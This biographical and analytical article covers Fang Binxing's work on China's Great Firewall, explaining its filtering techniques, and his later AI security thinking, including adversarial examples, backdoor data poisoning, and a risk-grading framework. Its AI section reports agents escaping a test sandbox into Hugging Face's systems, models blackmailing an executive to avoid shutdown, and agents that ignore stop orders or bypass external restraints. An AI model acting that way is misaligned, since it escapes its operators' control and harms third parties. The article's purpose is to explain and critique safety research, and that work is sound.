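# Fang Binxing on AI security and cybersecurity

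## Career in network security and the Great Firewall, 1989 to 2016

Fang Binxing (方滨兴, born 1960) is a Chinese computer scientist who designed key parts of the Great Firewall, the laws and technical systems China uses to block or slow access to selected foreign internet content. He ran the national computer emergency response centre from 2000 to 2007 and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications from the end of 2007 to 2013. He has since worked on the security of artificial intelligence and advised on its supervision. His opinions on AI are influential in China largely because of the posts he holds. A conference biography, the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Fang Binxing* (2023), lists him as senior chief scientist at the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, head of a department at PengCheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering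 (CAE).

An academician is a member of the academy, a national body that advises the government, so the title brings prestige and the attention of officials. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears throughout Fang's work, means both "safety" (no accidental harm) and "security" (protection from attackers), so translators have to choose between them. "Security" usually fits his decades of work on viruses and intruders, but the choice is harder with AI, because a model can do damage with no attacker present. Two AI terms also recur. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text and often other media. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

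### From computer viruses to the emergency centre

Fang took his three degrees at the Harbin Institute of Technology, finishing his doctorate in 1989, and taught there until 1999. The dates come from a career timeline in Fang Yunyu's *Great Firewall father speaks out* (2011), an interview in the English edition of the state-owned Global Times. The reporter is not related to him. City University of Macau's *Academician Fang Binxing* traces his research on defence against computer viruses to 1989. In 1992 he published a monograph, *Computer Viruses and Their Prevention*, and by the late 1990s he had moved on to intrusion detection, which means recognising an attack from the traffic it produces. An intrusion detector can search data passing along a network for known patterns, just as a virus scanner searches the files on one machine, and a filter that looks for forbidden words uses a closely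 related technique.

In 1999 Fang joined the national computer emergency response centre, known as CNCERT, as its deputy chief engineer, and a year later he became its chief engineer and director. Such centres normally collect reports of attacks and coordinate the response, but according to The China Story's *Fang Binxing and the Great Firewall*, CNCERT also became responsible for developing key components of the filtering system. City University of Macau's biography of Fang credits him with the idea, in 1999, of a national information security infrastructure and with leading the development of its core systems. Neither that biography nor the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's mentions the firewall by name.

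In 2001 Fang received a special allowance from the State Council, China's cabinet, which The China Story presumes was for his censorship work. That year he also received an award from six party and government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the party's Organization Department. The CAE elected him in 2005. In 2007 he became a special adviser on information security to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and that December he became head of the university.

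Fang remained involved in filtering research after leaving the centre. According to Wu in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, he founded the National Engineering Laboratory for Information Content Security at the end of 2008, and some of its staff formed MESA, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in 2012. Wu considers MESA part of an important branch of the firewall's research and development. Wu wrote this after more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked in September 2025 from MESA and Geedge Networks, a company founded in 2018 with Fang as chief scientist.

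### How the filtering works, and what Fang did

The name "Great Firewall" covers several systems, with different teams for research, operations and hardware. Fang declined to tell the Global Times how it works ("It's confidential"), so most public knowledge comes from engineers who have tested the filter from outside. Visiting a website takes several steps, and the filter can interfere at each one.

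A user's computer first sends a query to a name server for the numeric address that matches a website's domain name. Traditionally, that query crosses the network as plain text, and the computer accepts the first answer in the right format. Filtering equipment on the line recognises the name and returns a false answer before the true one arrives. The browser then tries to connect to an address that does not host the site.

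A user who has a site's true address may still be blocked by a blacklist. International Business Times' *Great Firewall of China* describes traffic passing through six gateways, where the system can block particular addresses. The system drops packets sent to a listed address, and the browser eventually times out. This method takes few resources to run, but many unrelated sites can share one address, and blocking it blocks them all.

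If the address is not on the list, the connection opens and the filter can inspect the traffic. Data travel in packets, small blocks that each carry an address label and a piece of the message. Ordinary routing needs only the label, but with deep packet inspection an operator can also analyse the content and pattern of the traffic in real time (Tong and Cai, 2025, *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*). The equipment compares the text of a request, such as a page address or a search phrase, with a list of forbidden terms. To do this for a whole country, the software has to search for many strings at once without falling behind, and City University of Macau lists "high-efficiency text matching algorithms" among Fang's research fields.

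When the filter finds a match, it breaks the connection. The protocol that carries most web traffic lets either computer end a connection immediately by sending a reset message. The filter sends each computer a forged reset that appears to come from the other. Both computers close the connection, and the reader sees an error that looks like a technical fault. The inspecting equipment needs only a copy of the traffic to do this, so it does not have to delay every packet while it searches.

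Encryption defeats much of the keyword search. A virtual private network (VPN) wraps all of a user's traffic in an encrypted tunnel to a computer abroad, leaving the filter little more to examine than the tunnel's far end and the timing of the data. The filter then has to recognise the tunnels themselves. In 2011 China Digital Times carried an account from Andrew Lewman, then head of the Tor Project, which makes anonymity software. He said that a user in China would try to reach one of Tor's unlisted entry points, called bridges; "then there's a weird scan, and the bridge stops working". The scan suggests that the filter tests suspicious servers before blocking them. Fang called the struggle with VPNs everlasting and said that the firewall was behind. He also conceded that it often blocked an entire website over a few sensitive words, and compared it to airport guards who confiscate all water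 because their equipment cannot tell water from nitroglycerin.

Fang's role in the system is less well documented than the nickname "father of the Great Firewall" suggests. The Global Times reported that he had confirmed being head designer for key parts of it, and quoted him as saying that his design won because "my project was the most excellent", which implies that there were rival proposals. The system reportedly dates from 1998, a year before he left Harbin, and came online in about 2003, when he had been directing the emergency centre for three years. Time thought it perhaps unfair to credit one man with the work of unknown thousands of programmers and engineers. The evidence suggests that Fang was a senior designer and the head of a central institution while the technology was being developed. It does not show who decided what to block, and Fang said only that the future of the system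 was not up to him.

### The defence of filtering and the protests

In the same 2011 interview, Fang argued that filtering was a "common phenomenon around the world" and said that, as far as he knew, about 180 countries monitored the internet, including South Korea and the United States. He saw calls for a freer flow of information as a threat from foreign powers, and gave the example of North Korea, where he said opening the internet would give other countries the upper hand. He compared the firewall to traffic control, and citizens to drivers who obey the rules. Zhang Zhi'an, a journalism scholar at Fudan University whom the newspaper quoted in the same article, called the firewall a "natural reaction to something newborn and unknown", a line sometimes wrongly credited to Fang.

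The argument from other countries is weaker than it sounds, because monitoring traffic is not the same as blocking it, and Germany's ban on neo-Nazi sites, which the newspaper offered as a parallel, is much narrower than blocking Facebook and YouTube. The reporter noted that Fang avoided comparing how much other countries censor, or what. His critics raised different objections. Hong Bo, a technology blogger in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Father of China's 'Great Firewall' is unrepentant* (2011), that blocking open-source sites such as the one for Google's Android did far more harm to the country's development than censoring anti-government material. The citizen journalist Zola said in Index on Censorship's *Father of the firewall in controversial interview* (2011) that the people never gave Fang this power, and that he would vote against him if given a vote. Fang responded by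 comparing his detractors to failed visa applicants who insult the visa officer.

The Chinese-language edition of the Global Times never ran the interview, and the English edition soon took it off its website, according to Vice's *Father of Great Firewall Speaks Out, Is Promptly Censored*. Vice recovered the text from Google's cache.

In December 2010 Fang opened an account on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblog service, and received nearly 10,000 messages within three hours, few of them friendly. He closed it within days. On 19 May 2011 he went to Wuhan University to lecture, and a Twitter user, @hanunyi, said he had thrown an egg at Fang, which missed, and two shoes, one of which hit. Olesen (2011) reported the attack for the Associated Press in *Designer of Chinese web controls hit by shoe*, with the caution "if true". The evidence was the thrower's posts and photographs, and a police officer's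 confirmation that colleagues had gone to the university to investigate a shoe-throwing incident aimed at Fang. Fang's office denied that the incident had happened (Boing Boing, 2011). The police inquiry makes it unlikely that the whole story was invented, but the claim that a shoe hit Fang rests on the thrower's word.

Weibo then blocked searches for Fang's name. Radio Free Asia's *Netizens Laud Shoe Protest* recorded a joke that went round, in which Fang demands to know why the organisers took no precautions when people had discussed the plan on Twitter beforehand. The organisers reply that they could not get onto Twitter because of the firewall.

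Fang announced on 27 June 2013 that he was resigning as university president, citing poor health, and the published speech drew thousands of angry comments. In March 2016 the new Cyber Security Association of China, whose members include the country's biggest internet and telecom companies, elected him its head, according to China Digital Times' *Father of the Great Firewall*.

On 2 April 2016, Fang gave a lecture titled "Defining Cyberspace Security" at his old institute in Harbin. He wanted to demonstrate that South Korea also censored the internet, as he had argued in 2011, by blocking some pornographic sites and links to North Korean ones. The Great Firewall blocked the South Korean page he tried to open, so he set up a VPN in front of the audience to get around it. The university cancelled the questions that were to follow. This account comes from the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao. International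 Business Times and *The Architect of China's Great Firewall Was Himself Blocked by the Firewall* (Campbell, 2016) both relied on it.

The commercial VPNs that most private users relied on were officially forbidden, yet by one estimate almost a third of China's 650 million internet users had used them in the last quarter of 2015. Mark Natkin, who ran a research firm in Beijing, told Campbell that the government tolerated this because businesses and universities needed material from abroad. Fang had needed such material for his lecture.

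### Chongqing and Moscow

Two reports connect Fang with surveillance and censorship beyond the national firewall, and they rest on very different evidence.

In April 2012 Jonathan Ansfield and Ian Johnson reported in The New York Times that Bo Xilai, the recently dismissed party chief of Chongqing, had run a wiretapping operation that reached the calls of China's top leaders, including President Hu Jintao, and that Fang had helped to create the system. Bo's police chief, Wang Lijun, was its main architect. A government media official called it "a comprehensive package bugging system covering telecommunications to the Internet", a quotation that The Diplomat's *Bo Xilai and Wiretapping* (2012) repeated. PRI (2012) pointed out that the newspaper's sources, nearly a dozen party figures including editors, academics and people with military ties, were all anonymous. The Diplomat saw no reason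 to doubt them, but it also expected the leadership to use the allegations to rule out any comeback by Bo. Party insiders therefore had a motive to exaggerate the operation, and the evidence for Fang's role is the newspaper's reporting from sources whom outsiders cannot question.

In April 2023 the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) published *Leaked Files Show China And Russia Sharing Tactics On Internet Control, Censorship*, based on notes, recordings and emails that its reporters had verified. The files cover closed meetings in 2017 and 2019 between the Cyberspace Administration of China and Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator. The Russians asked how to disrupt VPNs and regulate messaging apps, and the Chinese asked how Russia managed media coverage of protests. The files are not about Fang, and RFE/RL does not place him at the meetings. In December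 2015, in Beijing, Fang and Igor Shchyogolev, a Kremlin aide on internet matters, agreed to hold a joint conference, according to Denis Davydov, who described the agreement to The Guardian in 2016. Davydov was director of the Safe Internet League, the Russian lobby group that organised the conference.

The conference itself is better documented. Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing in Eurozine's *China*, report that Fang was in the Chinese delegation at the First Russia–China Cyber Forum in Moscow on 27 April 2016, less than four weeks after the Harbin lecture. The organisers' joint plan had two points: coordination at the United Nations and joint action to keep the two countries' top-level domains (.ru and .cn) safe and stable. Neither point provided for a transfer of filtering technology, but Borogan and Soldatov report that talks on censorship intensified afterwards.

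Fang called for "internet sovereignty" in a 2011 speech, and on 25 October 2016 he opened a Russian information security forum in Beijing by saying that "Cyberspace sovereignty is a natural extension of national sovereignty". Under this doctrine, a state has jurisdiction over internet platforms and data, much as it has over its territory.

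## First account of AI security: attacks on AI systems and loss of human control

Fang works on AI security at two universities in southern China. He is a professor at Guangzhou University and honorary president of its Cyberspace Institute of Advanced Technology, and chief academic adviser to the computing college at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. Colleagues from both universities wrote chapters with him for *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (2025), which he edited.

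Fang's interest in AI security is older than that book. *人工智能安全* ("Artificial Intelligence Security"), a Chinese book by other authors, cites a 2020 book of the same title by Fang and his June 2020 article "My View on AI Security". The article came out more than two years before ChatGPT, when most research on attacking AI dealt with programs that classify images.

### Three kinds of *anquan*

The 2025 book divides its subject into "AI for security", "AI security" and "AI safety". AI for security means using AI in network attack and defence. AI security concerns the weaknesses of AI systems, and AI safety concerns the harm those systems do to others. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and a self-driving car misreads the sign, the misreading is a problem of AI security and the crash that follows is a problem of AI safety. A program that learned to spot such stickers and warned the car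 would be AI for security.

The book bases its distinction on whether the AI system is at risk or causes the harm, which differs from the usual English distinction between accidents and attacks.

Fang returned to AI for security in a talk on 20 November 2026 to the Chinese Information Processing Society, which he chairs. Xiao (2026) reported in *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How should we set boundaries for agents?") his view that any new technology has two effects on security. The "enabling effect" helps both attackers and defenders. Criminals can use AI for deepfake fraud, and either side can use it to search for software flaws. Defenders can also use it to link events by time and place to raise more precise alerts. The "accompanying effect" is the new danger the technology brings.

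In the *AI Security* chapter on AI's own weaknesses, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these weaknesses "intrinsic security". (The framework Fang co-wrote in 2026 uses "internal" differently, for errors a model makes with no attacker present.) The chapter divides an AI system into data, framework, algorithm, model and operation, and argues that a weakness in any of these can cause security problems for the whole system. Zhaoquan Gu is the corresponding author and Fang is the last of four authors, so the details may owe more to Gu.

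Data are the examples a system learns from. An attacker can tamper with them, or try to extract private records from the finished system. A framework is a shared software library on which developers build, so a flaw in one can affect many programs at once. According to a report cited in *人工智能安全*, the Chinese security company 360 disclosed 24 vulnerabilities in one such library, Google's TensorFlow, in September 2020. The algorithm is the procedure by which the system learns, and the model is the result, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Operation covers the running system, including its servers, sensors and user accounts.

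A network engineer would divide a bank's computer system into parts in much the same way. The method works well for frameworks and operation, where many flaws are ordinary bugs that a programmer can patch. It works less well for the two best-known attacks on AI, because each involves more than one part.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. If the input is a picture, a person may not notice the change. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how such a small change can have a large effect.

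A hypothetical program tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. It reads 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a fixed weight of either +0.5 or −0.5, and adds up the results. A negative total means a stop sign and a positive one means a speed limit. A photograph of a stop sign scores −2, so the program classifies it correctly.

The attacker now raises every brightness value with a positive weight by 0.01, or one per cent of its range, and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the score. Together the 1,000 changes add 5, so the score goes from −2 to +3 and the program reports a speed limit.

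Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.16 (0.005 times the square root of 1,000). A model can therefore cope well with dirt on the lens and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights. The attack gets easier as the number of input values grows. With 100,000 values and the same weights, changing each by 0.0001 would be enough.

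A neural network has many layers, and no single weight describes the effect of one input, so the attacker calculates how much the output would change if each input moved slightly. The attacker then shifts every input in the direction that makes the output worse. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) and argued that neural networks behave enough like a weighted sum of their inputs for small changes to add up. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can often train a substitute and use it to develop the attack, because examples that fool one model frequently fool another.

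Gu and Fang (2025) ask in *The Future of AI Security* whether advances in information technology will provide "a perfect solution". The history of defences against adversarial examples is discouraging. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of the first. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported attacks that defeated it every time. Developers can also add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. This makes similar attacks harder, but an attacker can look for a kind of change that the training did not cover.

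The five-part scheme does not make clear which part is at fault in the stop-sign example. The data may be accurate, the framework free of bugs and the algorithm correctly written. The weakness is in the model, but it results from training, and the attacker exploits it while the system is in operation.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting harmful examples in the training data so that the model learns faulty behaviour. With the road signs, the attacker could add photographs of stop signs that carry a small yellow sticker and label them as speed limit signs. The model learns to associate the sticker with a speed limit. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes a normal test, and the fault appears only when someone puts such a sticker on a real stop sign.

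Engineers call this hidden response a backdoor. Tianyu Gu and colleagues demonstrated one with traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). In the same year Xinyun Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition system with about 50 planted samples and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Poisoning can therefore work even when the attacker controls very little of the data. Unlike an adversarial example, though, it requires some way to get examples into the training set.

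Adding a lot of clean data may not counteract the poisoned data. More photographs of ordinary stop signs do not correct what the model has learned about the sticker, because the sticker appears in none of them. They might even strengthen the backdoor by teaching the model to behave normally whenever the sticker is absent. A developer who tests one batch of data and finds it harmless therefore cannot assume that it will remain harmless when mixed with other data.

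### Loss of control

Neither attack requires an AI system with aims of its own. The third part of Fang's scheme includes harm without an attacker, when a system does something its operators didn't want. Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control" in 2025, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In the glossary, the term can mean that a system stops following rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A chatbot that insults customers is out of control only in the first sense, because its owner can still switch it off.

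Fang's own term is "derived security" (衍生安全). In the November 2026 talk, he said its central feature was unwanted and unauthorised action by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. He said this can happen even when the technology is not defective. As evidence, he mentioned an OpenAI agent that escaped its limits and agents that blackmailed people.

The OpenAI case is probably the one described in Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), *人工智能安全风险凸显* ("AI safety risks come to the fore"), a report on a Beijing forum held that July. OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. The blackmail case resembles a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models placed in a fictional company learned from emails that an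 executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair. Because the blackmail took place in an invented setting, it is weaker evidence of how models behave in real use than the break-in, which reached another company's systems.

Fang said there is no evidence that AI has self-awareness or feelings, but that it can be dangerous without them. An agent that can plan and revise its goals becomes a threat once its goal carries more weight than its constraints. It then treats rules and human intervention as obstacles, and may evade them, manipulate people or seize resources.

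In another invented example, an agent gains 10 points for finishing a task and loses 4 for ignoring an order to stop. It scores 0 if it obeys and 6 if it carries on, so an agent that plans for the highest score carries on, whether or not it is conscious. If its designers raise the penalty to 12, carrying on scores −2, so the agent stops.

The example also suggests that not all of Fang's conditions are necessary, since the agent ignores the order without ever revising its goal. The ability to revise goals adds a separate risk, because the running agent may no longer be the one people tested. An agent also needs some power to act. Without tools or a network connection, it could do little except try to persuade its operators.

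A heavy penalty does not guarantee safety either, because it works only if it applies to what the agent does. If the designers penalize the agent for ignoring a stop order but forget to penalize it for copying itself to another computer beforehand, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

Fang traces the problem to training. Traditional models learn from a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the right answer. He says this provides "procedural justice" (过程正义), meaning that a standard process keeps the model's behaviour within bounds. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward function, which scores results, and Fang thinks pursuing the best result weakens safety constraints.

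This is partly right, but the contrast is too sharp. A loss function usually scores outputs too, and does not control how a network arrives at them, as adversarial examples show. Designers can also write rewards that penalise rule-breaking or score each step. The more important difference is that traditional training supplies a correct answer for each example, while reinforcement learning lets a system find its own route to a high score, including routes that nobody thought to forbid. If a badly chosen reward causes an agent to overreach, the training was defective, so it is hard to separate derived security from intrinsic security as cleanly as Fang does.

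### The safety hoop and the "four no's"

As a remedy, Fang's book proposes a "safety hoop" (保险箍), an external restraint on "artificial intelligence actants", roughly AI systems that act on the world as well as producing answers. The book also sets out ways to assess and detect these systems. A project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering has since adopted the term. For Chinese readers, the word for "hoop" recalls the golden band in the novel *Journey to the West*, which tightens around the Monkey King's head when his master recites a spell. While the band stays on, the master can control the Monkey King without understanding him or improving his character.

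Engineers cannot yet fully explain why a large model produces a particular output, so an external restraint is attractive because it does not depend on such an explanation. But it must detect a forbidden action in time to stop it, and the system must be unable to remove or bypass the restraint. OpenAI's isolated test environment was also an external restraint, and the models got out of it. A better restraint may still be possible, but restraining a system gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

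At the July 2026 forum, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, argued that scattered defences cannot cover every risk. He proposed combining external rules with an internal design that gives a model a sense of itself, the ability to take another's point of view, and empathy, so that it can form moral judgements. His team had catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models. According to Zhao and colleagues, he concluded that many risks have yet to appear. The count is consistent with that, but also with models never acquiring most of those behaviours. One difficulty with Zeng's proposal is that people would have to check that a model's moral judgement was sound before relying on it.

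Fang's November 2026 talk kept to outside limits. His "four no's" each permit an ability and withhold a power, as Xiao reports:

- An AI system may plan for itself, but may not rewrite its ultimate goal.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but may not set up a self-sustaining cycle of expansion.
- It may call on tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

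The last two rules are close to ordinary network security. An operator can cap an agent's computing budget and keep control of its passwords, though the break-in at Hugging Face shows that a capable agent may find a way around such controls. The rule on self-improvement requires a person to approve each new version, but this offers little protection unless that person can test what has changed. The rule on goals is the hardest to enforce, because an inspector cannot read a trained model's goals directly, and an agent whose goals have changed may behave as before until it has a reason to act differently.

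## The 2026 framework for rating large language model risks

The "four no's" forbid certain powers to every AI system. Most decisions about AI are more ordinary, such as which of a chatbot's many possible failures a hospital or ministry should deal with first. In 2026 Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun, Qi Jiayin and Fang proposed a way to grade these failures in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance"), published in the CAE's journal, 中国工程科学. Jia is the first author and Qi, a professor at Guangzhou University, is the corresponding author. Fang is listed last, and the paper has no statement of who did what, so it is safest to credit the group.

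The 2026 paper criticizes earlier research for rarely connecting the technical causes of failures, which engineers trace, with the social harm, which other scholars study. Regulators agree that rules should match the risk but have no standard way to measure it.

### Internal safety and application security

Jia and colleagues classify risks by what triggers them. "Internal safety" (内生安全) covers faults that arise without an attacker, such as invented facts or biased wording. "Application security" (应用安全) covers harm that an outsider deliberately causes, for instance with a prompt that bypasses the model's rules. They compare internal safety to a person's constitution and application security to the immune system.

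Both Chinese terms contain *anquan*, which the paper's English abstract translates as "safety" for internal risks and "security" for external ones, in line with ordinary English usage. The "intrinsic" weaknesses of Gu and colleagues are a different group, because that label applies regardless of who triggers the harm. A poisoned training set is an intrinsic problem in Fang's 2025 book, because the data are part of the system, but an application problem in the 2026 paper, because somebody poisoned the data.

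Jia and colleagues derive their two headings from theory. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that a complex system sustains itself by reproducing its own structure, and they liken this to the repeated training of a model, with invented facts and bias as unavoidable by-products. They also use two approaches from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. They apply "Safety-I", which tries to stop known failures from happening again, to attacks, and "Safety-II", which tries to keep a system working as conditions change, to internal faults. The theories fit only loosely, since models don't reproduce themselves (companies train them) and attackers keep inventing new methods. The rest of the method doesn't depend on Luhmann or Hollnagel.

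A more practical difficulty is that the framework defines application security in two ways. The theoretical part includes honest mistakes by users, while the classification requires a clear intention to attack. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot and the chatbot later repeats them to a stranger, the leak belongs under application security by the first definition and internal safety by the second.

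### From 219 papers to 523 cases

The group started from 219 core publications, mostly from 2020 to 2025, and extracted the factors that cause or worsen LLM risks. They sorted these factors into ten dimensions. Five are technical: model architecture, training, inference (how the trained model produces an answer), system implementation and safety mechanisms. The other five are social and cover the setting of use, user interaction, responsibility within organisations, regulation and wider social effects.

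These dimensions shaped the "risk label card", a standard form for recording one case. It also has fields for the trigger, the people affected, and how hard the problem is to detect and prevent. A sample card describes a trick in which users told ChatGPT to play a character that ignored its rules. The training entry lists a shortage of examples of such attacks, and the regulation entry lists the difficulty of fitting the trick into existing law.

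Six LLMs, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, filled in the cards. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the answers were. If the models broadly agreed, the answer with the highest similarity score became the provisional consensus. Otherwise, three human experts reviewed the card, and two more settled any remaining dispute.

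On 100 test cases, this process raised Cohen's kappa from 0.74, the figure for purely human labelling, to 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters used two labels equally often, they would agree on half the cases by chance. A kappa of 0.74 would then mean agreement on 87 per cent of cases, and 0.89 would mean almost 95 per cent. That is a real gain in consistency, but the labels could still be wrong, because different LLMs learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. The human experts saw only the cards on which the models disagreed. If they had also read a random sample of the other cards, they could have estimated how many shared mistakes they missed.

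After discarding low-confidence cards, the group kept 523 cases from January 2021 to December 2024. The United States accounts for 210, China for 143, the European Union for 93 and other places for 77. The paper calls them real cases but also describes the collection as a mixture of academic and real-world material. Since the cases came from publications and incident databases, the counts depend partly on what people report.

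The group then sorted the cards by similarity into 28 types and nine broader categories. Internal safety has 255 cases and application security 268.

| Dimension | Category | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety | Hallucination | Factual errors; contradictions in reasoning |
| Internal safety | Bias and discrimination | Systematic bias; social stereotypes; loaded wording |
| Internal safety | Limits of ability and transparency | Answering beyond the model's competence; giving no traceable basis |
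| Internal safety | Privacy and sensitive information | Personal data; trade secrets; controlled information |
| Application security | Training contamination | Data poisoning; backdoors; altered weights; malicious fine-tuning |
| Application security | Adversarial examples | Attacks with inside knowledge; attacks without it; attacks that work on many models |
| Application security | Prompt manipulation | Requests beyond permission; false identities; gradual persuasion; instructions hidden in outside material |
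| Application security | Service abuse | Overloading; unauthorised deployment; intellectual property infringement |
| Application security | Information theft | Probing defences; copying a model; checking whether data were in the training set; reconstructing training data |

Jia and colleagues present the two-way split as a finding from the 28 groups. It only weakly confirms their theory, because the card already had a field for marking each case as internal or application. The even split also fits poorly with their description of internal risks as frequent and attacks as rare, although counts of reported cases are not a reliable measure of how often either occurs.

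To validate the classification, three independent experts applied it to seven AI applications. Their average marks ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5. According to the text, the categories covered more than 85 per cent of risks and classification was more than 87 per cent accurate. In the results table, however, 0.85 and 0.87 measure how far the experts agreed on coverage and accuracy, so the group may have mistaken agreement for performance. Seven applications are also very few for testing 28 types.

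### The formula and the matrix

The grading method adapts DREAD, a scoring system from software security that takes its name from five criteria: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each gets a score from 1 to 9. A risk scores high on exploitability, for example, if any ordinary user could trigger it, and low if it takes expert skill or a lot of resources. The group combines the scores into two numbers:

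impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

Experts set the weights by comparing the criteria in pairs. They judged damage one and a half times as important as the number of users, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They judged reproducibility and exploitability equally important, and each twice as important as discoverability. The paper reports that these judgements passed a consistency test. Passing was almost guaranteed, because a single comparison between damage and users cannot be inconsistent and the three likelihood comparisons agree exactly. The test does not show that 0.6 is a better weight for damage than 0.8.

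A matrix then converts impact and likelihood into a grade:

| Impact | Likelihood above 7 ("frequent") | Above 3, up to 7 ("possible") | 1 to 3 ("occasional") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 (severe) | High | High | Medium |
| Above 3, up to 7 (moderate) | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 1 to 3 (slight) | Low | Low | Low |

The "frequent" and "possible" columns are identical, so likelihood affects the grade only by being above 3 or not. The weights also limit which risks can be graded high. Even with damage at the maximum of 9, impact exceeds 7 only if the score for affected users is above 4. A fault that could kill a few isolated people therefore gets a medium grade at most, although the paper's text classifies life-endangering hallucinations as high risk.

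Coarse grids often have such problems. Jia and colleagues cite Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) when they introduce the matrix, but in that paper Cox warns about the method. He showed that matrices can put very different risks in the same box and even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

### The drug-information case

To demonstrate the method, the group grades the risk that a chatbot in a search engine gives patients wrong information about medicines. Damage scores 9 because a wrong answer could kill, and affected users scores 9 because people all over the world use search engines. Exploitability scores 8 because any patient can run into the problem by asking an ordinary question. Reproducibility scores 7 and discoverability scores 6.

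impact = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

likelihood = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

The result is high risk because it is both severe and frequent. Jia and colleagues report that only 54 per cent of 500 chatbot answers agreed with the scientific consensus, while 42 per cent could cause mild or moderate harm and 22 per cent could cause severe harm or death.

Those percentages describe 20 selected answers, not all 500. In April 2023, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues put ten common questions about each of 50 drugs to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as reported in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2025). Three of the researchers picked out 20 answers because they were inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous, and seven experts in medication safety rated only those. Twenty-two per cent therefore amounts to between four and five answers, rather than the 110 it would be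 out of 500. Mean accuracy across the full set was 88.7 per cent. The harm figures also do not account for how likely the harm was, and the experts considered it highly likely in only 3 per cent of their ratings.

The misreading makes the chatbot look far worse than it was, but it does not change the grade. A wrong answer can still be fatal, so damage stays at 9. Andrikyan and colleagues tested one search engine and asked each question once per drug, which weakens the case for the scores on affected users and reproducibility. Lowering those scores to 5 and 3 would give an impact of 7.4 and a likelihood of 5.6, which is still high risk. None of the five criteria directly measures how often a chatbot is wrong, so a chatbot could become much more accurate and keep the same grade.

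### Hidden risks

In their discussion, Jia and colleagues treat risks that are hard to spot as worse. They write that hallucinations tend to get a high impact rating because they combine serious damage with low discoverability, and they rate the theft of core information as high risk when it is hard to detect. But in their formula, discoverability does not affect impact, and a higher discoverability score raises likelihood, so an obvious fault scores worse than a hidden one.

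For example, a hypothetical risk might score 9 for damage, 5 for affected users, and 3 each for reproducibility and exploitability. Its impact is 7.4, which is severe. If discoverability is 3, likelihood is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 3, and the grade is medium. If discoverability is 9, meaning that the fault shows up readily in normal use, likelihood is 4.2 and the grade rises to high, even though the fault is easier to catch.

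The rule makes more sense in ordinary software security, where discoverability means how easily an attacker can find a flaw. An attacker must find a flaw to exploit it, although some security teams give every flaw the maximum discoverability score so as not to rely on flaws staying hidden. A hallucination, however, causes harm when the user fails to notice it. The group could fix this by separately scoring how easily attackers can find a weakness, which would raise likelihood, and how hard the harm is to notice, which would raise impact.

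Discoverability can change the grade only when reproducibility and exploitability add up to more than 3 and no more than 7, so the problem affects only risks that are hard to trigger on demand. It usually doesn't affect a reliable backdoor, because high reproducibility keeps the likelihood high. It does affect leaks of private data, which the paper describes as random and hard to trigger. If a leak of medical records scored 2 for both reproducibility and exploitability, it would need more than 7 for discoverability to get the high grade that the paper assigns to such leaks. The group also writes that privacy leaks are always at least a medium risk, but its table of examples lists leaked hobbies as low.

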